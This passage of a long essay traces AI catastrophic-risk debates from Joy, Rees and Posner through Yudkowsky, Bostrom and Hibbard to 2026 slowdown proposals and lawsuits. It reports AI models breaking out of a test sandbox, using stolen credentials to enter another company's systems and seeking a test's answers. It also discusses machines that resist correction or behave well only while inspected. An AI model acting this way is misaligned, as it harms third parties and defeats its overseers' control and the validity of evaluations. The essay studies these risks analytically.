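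That conclusion does not follow from his figures. The collider had been running since 2000, and closing it would not recover the $600 million already spent to build it. Each further year would bring $250 million in benefits, cost $130 million to run and add $60 million in expected losses, which leaves a surplus of $60 million. His figures therefore support running a collider that already exists, though not building one.

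The probability is even less certain. Parson explains that Posner chose a number between two estimates, one of them from an early draft of a Brookhaven study whose later version put the risk ten times higher. The revised figure of one in 500,000 a year gives an expected loss of about $10 billion over ten years, while the estimate from CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives about $10 million. Both were meant as upper limits, and most physicists thought the true risk was far smaller. Parson also notes that lowering the annual benefits from $250 million to $200 million would make the collider a bad investment even if it posed no danger.

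Physicists at Harvard told Hemel that the risk was effectively zero. One of them pointed out that high-energy cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for a very long time without turning it into strange matter. Posner had anticipated this argument in the book. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target and tends to scatter the nuclei, whereas two beams that meet head-on might leave the pieces close enough to clump. He was also suspicious of the reassurances from Brookhaven's four assessors, because the laboratory had chosen them itself and he thought they might benefit from the collider's success. The complaint was fair, and it would apply at least as well to a company that assessed its own robots.

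### When nobody knows the probability

Posner knew that most of his probabilities were guesses, and he had several ways of proceeding without good ones.

One of Posner's methods, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, was to work out what probability of disaster would justify current spending. Governments were spending about $3.9 million a year on asteroids. If a strike would cost $3 quadrillion, that budget makes sense only if the chance of one is about one in 800 million a year. Experts put it at one in 250,000, roughly 3,000 times higher, so the budget was probably far too small. The method requires only some confidence that the real probability is much higher or lower than the one implied by the budget.

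Parson found a mistake in Posner's reasoning, though he tolerated it because the numbers Posner compared were very far apart. A large expected loss does not show that more spending is worthwhile. The right amount to spend on prevention is zero if no available measure would reduce the risk, however bad the disaster. It may be far less than the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate the risk.

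Another method was to look for a "tolerable window", a range of spending that is neither far too low nor far too high. Posner applied this to a planned upgrade of the collider, which would make collisions up to 40 times as frequent. He concluded that Brookhaven should postpone the upgrade while physicists learned more, since a delay would do little harm and might improve the estimate.

Posner also had a general bias towards safety, which Parson notes he called a "modest version of the precautionary principle". He thought that people in rich countries gained little happiness from getting richer, so more wealth was unlikely to justify a greater risk of catastrophe. If he was right, this is a strong argument against hurrying to build superintelligent machines for economic reasons. The argument is weaker in countries where people are still poor, and Posner never made clear when he was relying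 on it.

This was still far from precaution as Rees used the term, which meant holding back an experiment that had even a small chance of causing a global catastrophe. Posner would ask what the experiment was worth. If the collider's benefits had been $300 million a year instead of $250 million, his figures would have supported building it, even with the same risk to the Earth. Pielke, in *Governing Risky Pandemic Research*, argues instead that any chance of apocalypse above zero made RHIC's expected cost infinite. Posner's answer to that kind of argument was that people refuse to sell their lives for any sum but accept small risks of death every day, so they do not treat life as infinitely valuable. An infinite cost would also be useless for choosing between dangers, because every remote chance of extinction would be equally intolerable.

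### The same arithmetic applied to AI

The table below, which is not Posner's, applies his dollar values for a life to three invented probabilities that AI will cause human extinction in a given year. The second column uses his $50,000 a life, and the third uses the $2 million he assumed for the asteroid. Both count twelve billion lives.

| Assumed annual chance | Expected annual loss at $50,000 a life | Expected annual loss at $2 million a life |
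|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $60 million | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6 billion | $240 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $600 billion | $24 trillion |

Suppose that the research brings benefits of $50 billion a year after its ordinary costs, which is another invented figure. If the risk is one in 10 million, the research should continue whether a life is valued at $50,000 or $2 million. If the risk is one in 1,000, it should stop at either value, and the higher value would make the expected loss more than half of what the world produced in 2004. If the risk is one in 100,000, the answer depends on the value of a life, because the benefits far exceed the expected loss at $50,000 but fall far short of it at $2 million.

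By this calculation, the research stops being worthwhile when the annual risk exceeds one in 12,000 at the lower price, or one in 480,000 at the higher. This is useful because anyone who defends the research on these terms has to argue that the risk is below the relevant figure, not just that it is small. But nobody in 2004 had evidence that could distinguish a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 5 million. Even the collider's assessors, who had a theory of quarks and some evidence from the Moon, produced estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

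The calculation does show that Posner's reason for setting robots aside was inadequate by his own standards. If extinction is 40 years away, discounting the $600 trillion loss at 3 per cent still leaves about $184 trillion. Delay makes action less urgent only if people will be able to act just as effectively later. They may well be able to do more about an asteroid by then, but rival companies and armies may have come to depend on AI, as Kaczynski had imagined.

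Cost-benefit analysis favours cheap measures. Suppose a research programme on safe machine goals costs $10 million a year. If the annual risk is one in 100,000, the programme pays for itself at the lower price by removing one six-hundredth of the risk. If the risk is one in 10 million, it has to remove a sixth. Cost-benefit analysis could therefore have supported pre-emptive design long before it supported a ban. Parson's objection still applies, because a programme that discovers nothing removes none of the risk. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, also warned that officials should compare the annual costs of protection with annual expected losses, not with the total. That is sensible for tsunami warnings, but research on machine goals would cost money now and reduce a risk that might not exist for decades, so its costs and benefits would have to be compared over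 the whole period.

A single probability for "AI" also covers machines that may bring the same benefits at first but carry very different risks, such as one that accepts correction and one that resists it. A government might use an average of the two risks to decide whether to allow research on both, but it would do better to find out which kind a company was building. The benefits are just as hard to estimate. If Friedman's near-gods count as a benefit, $50 billion a year is far too low, but if Posner was right about them, they may count as a harm.

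### A science court, a review board and better-educated lawyers

Posner thought the law did little to control catastrophic risks, partly because lawyers did not understand science. He proposed requiring law students to show basic competence in mathematics, statistics and science. Stone noted that Posner had earlier wanted to shorten law school from three years to two, and that he did no cost-benefit analysis of making it harder.

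He also discussed a science court. In Stone's description, judges with scientific training would volunteer to serve on it and hear cases without juries. The judge would discuss the evidence at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure, instead of listening to lawyers question their hired experts. Rosen says the court would review dangerous government research projects. Posner also proposed a federal review board that could forbid any scientific research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. He wanted a Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response and, according to The Complete Review's *Catastrophe*, restrictions on the advanced study of science by foreigners in the United States.

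RHIC was an easy case for such institutions because the federal government owned it, scientists had published estimates of the danger, and anyone could see where it was and when it was running. AI research in private companies lacks all three advantages.

A court limited to government projects would have no authority over a private company. A court with wider powers could intervene, but only after somebody brought a case. Before an accident, the claimant would have to persuade the judge to stop a profitable business because of an argument about a machine that did not yet exist. A judge with a physics degree might follow the argument better than a jury would, but would still have no evidence of how likely an accident was. After an accident with a machine that resisted correction, the judgment might be impossible to enforce.

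The review board is the most promising proposal, because its power to forbid "any" dangerous research would cover private companies if Congress wrote the law that way. American governments have tended to apply such controls to research they fund. Zimmer and Mueller (2023), in *The New York Times*, reported that a federal committee had not vetted a university's experiment with a pathogen, partly because the university had used no federal funds for it. Members of an advisory board said that closing this gap would probably take new legislation. An AI review board with the same gap would not cover companies that fund their own research.

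Even with full powers, the board would have to recognise the dangerous research. A regulator can list pathogens by name, but a company improving a program that schedules hospital operations might not think of its work as scientific research, let alone as a risk to human survival. The board would need a rule about particular abilities, such as a machine's ability to rewrite its own software, and would have to find out which machines had them. The phrase "undue risk" does not help with this, and applying it seems to require that somebody has already done the cost-benefit analysis.

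Someone would also have to be responsible for doing the cost-benefit analysis. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that American agencies rarely apply it to catastrophic risks, mainly because of their procedures and less because of defects in the method. Car safety and air quality have regulators who must justify their rules, but in 2004 no American agency was responsible for regulating advanced AI. Posner's Center might have filled part of the gap by studying the subject and warning people, though it could not have stopped anyone. Peter remarked that the Center would have an incentive to convince people of risks to justify its existence. That incentive might be useful for a danger that everyone else found easy to ignore.

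Posner favoured a tax on emissions even though he thought nobody could give a meaningful probability for abrupt global warming. He expected the tax to do little to the use of fossil fuels at first, but to push companies to invent alternatives over the longer term. He seems not to have considered a similar policy for AI. A government could in principle tax machines that failed some test of accepting correction, which would give companies a reason to develop ones that passed. The difficulty is that nobody in 2004 had a test for a machine's goals comparable to measuring carbon dioxide, and a clever enough machine might behave well only while an inspector was there.

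### The objections of Rosen, Parson and the libertarians

Rosen, a law professor, thought the exercise failed because the numbers were arbitrary. Posner had acknowledged that the price of extinction and the probability of a strangelet disaster were arbitrary. Posner suggested that officials could skip the last multiplication and tell Congress that closing the collider would avoid a one-in-10-million chance of destroying the world, at a cost of $2.1 billion in lost benefits. Rosen asked what the elaborate calculations were for in that case.

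Posner's calculations are useful partly because they show which numbers matter. In the collider example, the decision depends on the probability of catastrophe and the benefits, and the construction cost ought not to affect it once the collider is running. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff took a similar view in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He understood Posner to be using economics to inform decisions without dictating them. But he also asked how Posner could know that society was doing too little about some risks and too much about others if nobody knew how large they were, and he thought the book passed over this rather quickly. Posner could point to craters as evidence of the risk from asteroids, but he had no comparable evidence for robots.

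Rosen's deeper objection was political. He argued that disagreements about how much danger to accept and what to give up for safety are about values, so they have to be settled by politicians rather than experts. He accused Posner of being "addicted to the rule of experts" and thought few of his proposals had any realistic chance in America. Rosen's argument is a good one against letting a board of economists decide how much liberty to exchange for security, but it is weaker against the cost-benefit calculation itself. Whether a certain machine would resist correction is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it yet. Voters could reasonably decide what risk to run, but someone would have to give them a rough estimate of it.

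Posner's defence was weak and relied on psychology. He argued that people are bad at thinking about very small probabilities, that films and false prophecies of doom had made catastrophes harder to take seriously, and that doing the arithmetic might correct for some of this. Stone also reports that Posner meant his policies as hypothetical examples for discussion. That makes the arbitrary numbers easier to forgive, but it is hard to reconcile with the confident conclusion that the collider should close.

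Parson was more sympathetic than Rosen, but his criticism was more damaging. He agreed that catastrophes deserved much more attention and thought Posner had done a real service by saying so. But he showed that Posner applied cost-benefit analysis unevenly and abandoned it when it became inconvenient. On bioterrorism, Posner estimated a loss of $1 quadrillion, compared it with about $2 billion of annual spending and concluded that the government should do more. He could not put a price on the main remedies, which were police powers and restrictions on research, so he relied instead on his own view that civil libertarians exaggerated the harm.

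Parson thought the collider raised a question that could not be expressed in money. The only obvious way to remove the danger was to give up a branch of science, and people's views on that depend on whether they see the pursuit of knowledge as one of the noblest human activities or as a kind of arrogance. AI research raises the same question. It also shares some of the difficulties Parson saw in bioterrorism, because the knowledge spreads easily and has many good uses. He thought cost-benefit analysis was much better suited to asteroids, where everyone wants the same outcome and the question is how much to spend on it.

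Libertarians objected to the remedies more than to the method. Peter feared a science court would favour researchers, and cited evidence that the specialist American court for patent appeals had come under the control of special interests. Posner had considered the same court and found no convincing evidence that it did better than ordinary ones. Peter also thought Posner underrated the danger of giving power to international agencies, since people can choose between many small governments but have no alternative to a single central one. This is a serious problem for any worldwide control of AI. Leaving AI to competing governments is also a problem, because a company that dislikes one country's safety rules can move to another.

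A more radical libertarian argument is that the state creates the dangers it claims to control. Private investors had little reason to build a collider like RHIC, which had no commercial use, so the federal government could have removed the risk by ending its subsidy. Posner thought ending it was politically unrealistic. For RHIC, this solution would have been simple and cheaper than a review board, but it would not have worked for AI, because private investors had a strong incentive to fund machines that could do people's jobs.

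## The reply from those who wanted safe goals designed in advance, 2002 to 2008

Another group of writers expected somebody to build superintelligent machines whatever governments did, so they concentrated on the machines' goals. According to Burden, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe one. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that a benevolent machine would need. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the dangers that could end human history. Bostrom had discussed the subject with Joy, whom he thanked.

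### The argument for getting the goals right first

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom wrote the case out as a list, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine much more capable than people may resist correction, and may succeed.
2. What such a machine does depends on its goals.
3. Good goals do not arise by default.
4. People must therefore get the goals right before the machine becomes that capable.

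Yudkowsky (2006) gives the fullest version of the reply in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, circulated two years before the book came out. He argues that programmers can rewrite a machine without its consent while it is less clever than they are, but once it becomes cleverer, they can probably correct it only if it is willing, so a fault in its goals may be permanent.

Yudkowsky thought this change could come suddenly, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked graphite and uranium at a steady pace, and with the fifty-seventh layer the pile could sustain a chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to its own intelligence leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. At an average of 1.0006, the process can continue without limit.

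The arithmetic is right, but the figure for an AI might fall as the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky admitted he could not calculate it. He assumed large jumps because he thought them likely, and because preparing for them would still be useful if progress turned out slow.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought it was a mistake to picture the machine as a hostile person. In Bostrom's example, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked, though it has no grudge against anyone. Yudkowsky wrote that any two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

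Posner had illustrated his warning about robots with *The Matrix*, which Yudkowsky used as an example of the error of attributing human emotions to machines. Agent Smith, a computer program, eventually shows his disgust with humanity through the same facial expression that people everywhere use. Bostrom also thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely. He suspected that such stories seem plausible because they make good films, whereas a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct would not be very enjoyable.

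The claim that good goals do not arise by default needs the most evidence, and Yudkowsky supported it with a story he said might be apocryphal. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

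The hospital machine in the earlier example did well for three years for much the same reason. But the tank story shows only that training can produce the wrong result, not that it usually does.

Yudkowsky also described a failure in which the program does what its makers intended. The first communists, he wrote, sincerely expected communism to make people happier. A machine with the goal of making people happier could discover that communism does not do so and try something else, but one with the goal of establishing communism would still pursue it after the same discovery.

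Bostrom argued that people had to act beforehand because they could not learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, as they had with dangers such as epidemics and nuclear accidents. He defined existential risks as those that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Almost by definition, nobody could learn from the final disaster, but people might still learn from smaller failures before it. Bostrom recognised this for meteorites, because small impacts help astronomers to estimate the risk of large ones, but he thought most serious existential risks had no such precedent. The makers of a strong AI might learn from the faults of a weak one, but perhaps not enough if the machine behaved well only while people could correct it.

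Even if all three premises are true, people could avoid the danger by never building the machine, which Yudkowsky himself called excellent advice. The argument for designing safe goals in advance therefore needs a fourth premise, that somebody will build it. Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least where it needs no rare materials or large factories. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people.

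Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, and that they would have to face its own dangers sooner or later. But if good goals are hard to design, an extra decade to work on them could help a great deal. Bostrom's rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out helps explain his preference. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just below the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down.

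### Where Joy, Rees and Posner stood on each premise

The table sets the three authors' views beside the argument, including its unstated assumption.

| Claim | Joy | Rees | Posner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superior machine may resist correction | Feared losing control, but mainly through copying and dependence | Thought machines taking over was probably science fiction, but did not rule it out | Thought robots might overpower people, but not for decades |
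| Its behaviour depends on its goals | Mentioned Asimov's laws without pursuing the question | No sign that he considered it | No sign that he considered it |
| Good goals do not arise by default | Came close, when he doubted people's ability to design software | No sign that he considered it | No sign that he considered it |
| Somebody will build the machine | Hoped that people would choose not to | Expected restrictions on science to fail | Wanted a board with the power to forbid dangerous research |

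Neither Joy nor Rees nor Posner argued that a superintelligent machine would have good goals by default, or that engineers could easily correct bad ones. Joy agreed with Bostrom that waiting for the first disaster would be too late, while Posner expected people to have time to learn by trial and error. Joy and Bostrom disagreed about whether a ban could hold, which depends more on governments and companies than on machines.

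### What the advocates of safe design said about the three works

Those who wanted safe goals designed in advance said very little in reply. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the controversy over Joy's article had drawn attention to some of the dangers on his own list, but he did not discuss it further.

In his January 2005 review of Posner, Peter McCluskey, who wrote the Bayesian Investor Blog, suggested that Posner had neglected AI because a knowledge of law and economics would contribute little to "more of an engineering problem that is unlikely to be solved by better laws". This account of Posner's motives is doubtful, because he wrote at length about particle accelerators even though preventing strangelets is a problem for physicists. He could ask whether a court or a board should make the physicists wait without knowing how to build a safer collider.

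McCluskey's remark is better as a description of the problem. Lawmakers cannot tell engineers how to give a machine a safe goal if nobody knows how, but once somebody does, a law could require companies to use the method. McCluskey later commented on a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on AI.

In that chapter Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)" on the global catastrophic risks of AI. The works by Joy, Rees and Posner were already in print, but his claim was defensible because none of them was mainly about AI. He also seems to have discounted his own long work of 2001.

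Bostrom was more generous. In *The Future of Humanity*, he put Posner's and Rees's books on his short list of serious ones, but on superintelligent machines he cited Yudkowsky's chapter instead. He also reported that Rees gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the century, the misreading that Rees had tried to correct. Bostrom sensibly warned readers of all such estimates, including his own, that people who think the dangers are severe are more likely to write about them.

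### Bill Hibbard's attempt to combine law and design

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted a law requiring safe goals. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he objected to two predictions in *Creating Friendly AI*, that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make their machines friendly.

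Hibbard replied that the owners of the most powerful AIs would choose the goals, not researchers. He expected these AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The corporations that owned them would want profits, and the governments would want political and military power. The objection is strong because even a perfect method of giving a machine safe goals would not make its owner use it.

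He also found a gap in Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness. To apply it, a machine would have to understand most people well enough to separate what all human minds share from what belongs to individual personalities. Only a superintelligence could do that, so until it became one, the machine would have to learn under other goals. Yudkowsky left those goals to its programmers, even though he was arguing for getting the goals right beforehand.

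Later that month, Hibbard (2003) set out three possible policies in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message to a mailing list. Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wished, or leave it unregulated, as the Singularity Institute preferred, or allow it under regulation. Hibbard thought that prohibition was impossible and that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe.

Yudkowsky answered by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said no advocate of regulation had yet been able to name one. Hibbard (2003) proposed a rule in a second message under the same title. Any machine that could learn, and could perform more than a certain number of operations a second, would have to start with "human happiness" as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices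 and body language. He guessed that the threshold should be a million billion operations a second (10^15), which he hoped would cover machines significantly more intelligent than people.

A government could enforce the rule by reserving such machines for a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Or it could license private projects, place inspectors in their design teams, and require designers to prove that they complied. Manufacturers could build powerful chips that detected when they were part of a large cluster and stopped working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Treaties would extend the system abroad, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as one does for nuclear energy.

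Hibbard's rule was far more specific than anything Joy, Rees or Posner proposed for AI. He also listed ways it might fail. A project might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power threshold in his rule, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire experts to build an unsafe machine in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The threshold would have soon become outdated, since by 2022 a single data-centre chip could perform about a million billion simple operations a second.

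The goal itself was a bigger problem. In his chapter, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's earlier version of it, published in 2001. He argued that a weak machine that seeks smiles can get them only by pleasing people, so it appears to work, but a superintelligence might get far more by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do and would not mistake tiny pictures for real ones.

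In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the machine would not be fooled, because it would not be trying to do what its programmers meant. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same tank photographs, could still sort them by the weather rather than by whether they showed tanks. By then Hibbard had proposed that the machine keep updating its idea of happiness, guided by agreement from the people it recognised, but Yudkowsky thought this made no relevant difference.

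Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, although he did not show that a program trained on faces, voices and bodies would accept tiny pictures. His argument requires only that the program would accept some substitute for human happiness that is easier to produce. If one exists, Hibbard's law would have required every powerful machine in the country to have the same dangerous goal.

Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard treated Friendly AI as a "relatively easy theoretical problem" whose main difficulty was political. Hibbard in effect made the opposite complaint in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), where he found Yudkowsky's newer proposal clearer than the old one but thought that it still discounted politics.

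The two men agreed about more than their quarrel suggests. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard rejected controlling machines by building fixed laws into them, and wanted to shape the values from which they learned. His laws were for the people who built the machines. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he disputed Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence would always get round the precautions of a lesser one. He thought designers could prevent this in advance by making a machine that did not want to get round them.

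Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed most about timing. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the very rapid growth that Vinge had called the Singularity. During that time, he thought, frightened voters would demand action and politicians would respond. If the jump came as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected, Congress would have no time to act once voters were alarmed, and Hibbard did not expect a serious political push for regulation before then.

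### *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Rees wrote the foreword and Posner a chapter on public policy towards catastrophe. Yudkowsky, a specialist in machine goals, wrote the chapter on AI, a subject that Rees and Posner had each covered in a few pages.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in his chapter that there were no statistics or precise theory from which to estimate the risk from AI, the same difficulty that Posner's method had. He thought this made AI more worrying. He was right that nobody could rule the danger out, but for the same reason nobody could show that it was large.

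Yudkowsky thought that the growth of computing power, on which Joy had based his dates, would also make intelligent machines more dangerous. With enough computing power, people could build an AI by brute force without understanding how it worked, and the extra power would not help make it friendly. Even so, he did not call for limits on supercomputers. He expected their power to be available in a laptop soon, and he doubted that restrictions would do much good, though he would not have put much effort into opposing them. Hibbard's enforcement scheme depended on such restrictions.

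The chapter sorts remedies by how many people have to cooperate. Relinquishment usually needs everybody. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless and compared it to dealing cards from a pack and hoping the ace of clubs never turns up.

Regulation needs only a majority, but it works only if the few who disobey cannot cause a global catastrophe alone. Yudkowsky accepted that, under that condition, a law might usefully require researchers to publish their plans for keeping an AI friendly, or penalise those whose machines did damage. This was a considerable concession, because in 2001 he had expected nothing workable from Congress.

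He thought it more likely that the first machine to pass some threshold of intelligence would determine everything that followed. In that case, a single team could avert disaster by building a friendly machine before anyone else built an unfriendly one. He pointed out that raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing global politics.

The plan does not need global agreement, but it requires one team to succeed on the first attempt. It also gives every team that considers itself careful a reason to hurry, and it does not answer Hibbard's question of who would choose the goals.

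Yudkowsky also had no design for the team to build. His main proposal since 2001 was that a machine should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought faster. Burden calls this a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and notes that it does not specify how much agreement is needed. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in June 2006 that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*.

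## What became of the three remedies, 2009 to 2026

### The forecasts of Joy and Rees

Joy expected that by 2030 industry could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A good personal computer of 2000 did roughly a billion calculations a second, so he was predicting about a million billion, which is also Hibbard's threshold. Single data-centre chips had reached that speed by 2022, eight years before Joy's date, at least for the simple arithmetic that AI uses. However, such a chip cost as much as a car, and few people had one at home. Manufacturers reached that speed with silicon, not with the molecular electronics Joy had expected.

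Joy also thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. The machines that alarmed their makers in 2026 were programs in data centres, with no bodies. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A program that can do its makers' work can help to build its successor, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. This is close to Joy's "small step", but it requires a great many chips rather than assemblers or robot-run factories.

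In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident that none of the three, Joy, Rees or Posner, had quite imagined. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment. They used an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

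Joy and Rees had worried mostly about fanatics, careless people and things that copy themselves. In this accident nobody intended harm, and the models behaved much like the hospital machine that shortened its waiting lists by keeping patients off them. The accident is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a machine can pursue the measure its makers chose in a way they never wanted. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model afterwards, so the accident is not evidence that such mistakes are permanent.

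Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond it, a judgment that has held up less well than Joy's date. By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were writing essays about how to slow machines that improve themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". Vinge had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came after 2030, and he may yet be right. Still, Rees had kept superintelligence on his list for the right reason, which was that experts are so often wrong about what is impossible.

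### Rees and the Cambridge centre

In 2012 Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. It was one of the first university centres to study superintelligent machines. Much of the interest in AI came from Price and Tallinn, though Rees had written a few pages about such machines in 2003. Price had met Tallinn in a taxi in Copenhagen, where Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

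In 2015, Rees told Edge that he thought the disagreement was mainly about how soon machines would overtake people. His own worries remained closer to the present. In his book *On the Future* (2018), he argued that if an algorithm sends people to prison or recommends them for surgery, they should be able to learn why. He has since said that he worries less about a takeover than about societies relying on networks whose failure could spread around the world. This worry is closer to Kaczynski's passage about dependence than to Good's intelligence explosion.

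His view of the distant future hardly changed, and he still expected electronic descendants of humanity to do most of the exploring beyond the Earth. He seems to have changed his view a lot on whether such machines would come, but much less on whether people needed to settle the machines' goals first.

### From relinquishment to "pacing"

Joy campaigned for relinquishment only briefly. In 2005 he joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where he looked for investments in clean energy. The next year the firm announced a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attack, a kind of shield that Joy had written in 2000 nobody could build in time.

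Specialists in AI risk did not take up his remedy either. A mid-2010s survey of their proposals covered everything from ignoring the problem to banning human-level AI entirely, but a ban was not among the options it favoured. For the short term, it favoured regulation, confinement, merging people with machines, and designs that people could control from outside. For the long term, it favoured machines that learn human values or resemble human minds.

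The idea returned in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be done safely, along with strong public support. Joy's proposal also covered parts of genetics and nanotechnology, and he never said how much of AI it included. The statement is clearer about its scope, and it is precaution by the definitions used here, because evidence of safety would end the ban. Rees might have reached the same position in 2003 if he had applied his rule about particle accelerators to machines.

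The next appeal came from employees of the leading laboratories, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-out. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause but did not want a pause.

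Joy had hoped that scientists would take an oath and refuse dangerous work. These signatories kept doing the work and asked for ways to slow it down. They cited competition, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies that would both rather slow down together than race will still race if each does best by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing alone. A promise to slow down helps only if each can see that the other is keeping it, so verification is the main part of any such agreement.

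Vinge had used the same reasoning to argue that restrictions were useless. The events of 2026 suggest that he overstated it, at least for short delays. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the July break-out had forced the company to pause training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither company has tried a delay of several years, the kind Vinge and Joy were arguing about.

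Others wanted a court to stop the race. On November 12 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The practices they called unlawful included recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

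The case resembles Posner's science court more than Joy's treaties, though it has an ordinary judge. A claimant in 2004 would have had only an argument, but the nonprofits could cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the defendants' own warnings. Amodei, for instance, had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Even if the nonprofits won on every claim, the ruling would bind only the defendants.

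| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Certain research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Governments by treaty, helped by scientists under oath | Inspection of laboratories and computer networks |
| Statement of 2025 | Superintelligence, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified | Not specified |
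| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Governments and companies together | With tools still to be developed |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | New models from five companies | A Californian court | Through the court's power over the defendants |

Joy remains the only one in the table with a plan for inspections, though it was sketchy. AI would be easier to inspect than he expected. He thought GNR would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, but so far this has been wrong for the most advanced AI. Companies train their largest models in data centres that are hard to hide, on chips that few factories can make, which is why the United States can restrict exports of the chips to China. In this respect AI in 2026 looks more like the bomb, which Joy considered the simpler problem, than like a plague.

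The comparison has limits. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that trains a harmless one, so inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing. Joy had expected companies to object over trade secrets, and people who have drafted treaties against superintelligence likewise accept that such inspections might leak sensitive information. Training may also come to need fewer chips as engineers find more efficient methods, and a treaty that relied on counting chips would then have to cover smaller and smaller data centres.

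### Amodei's proposal and Posner's board

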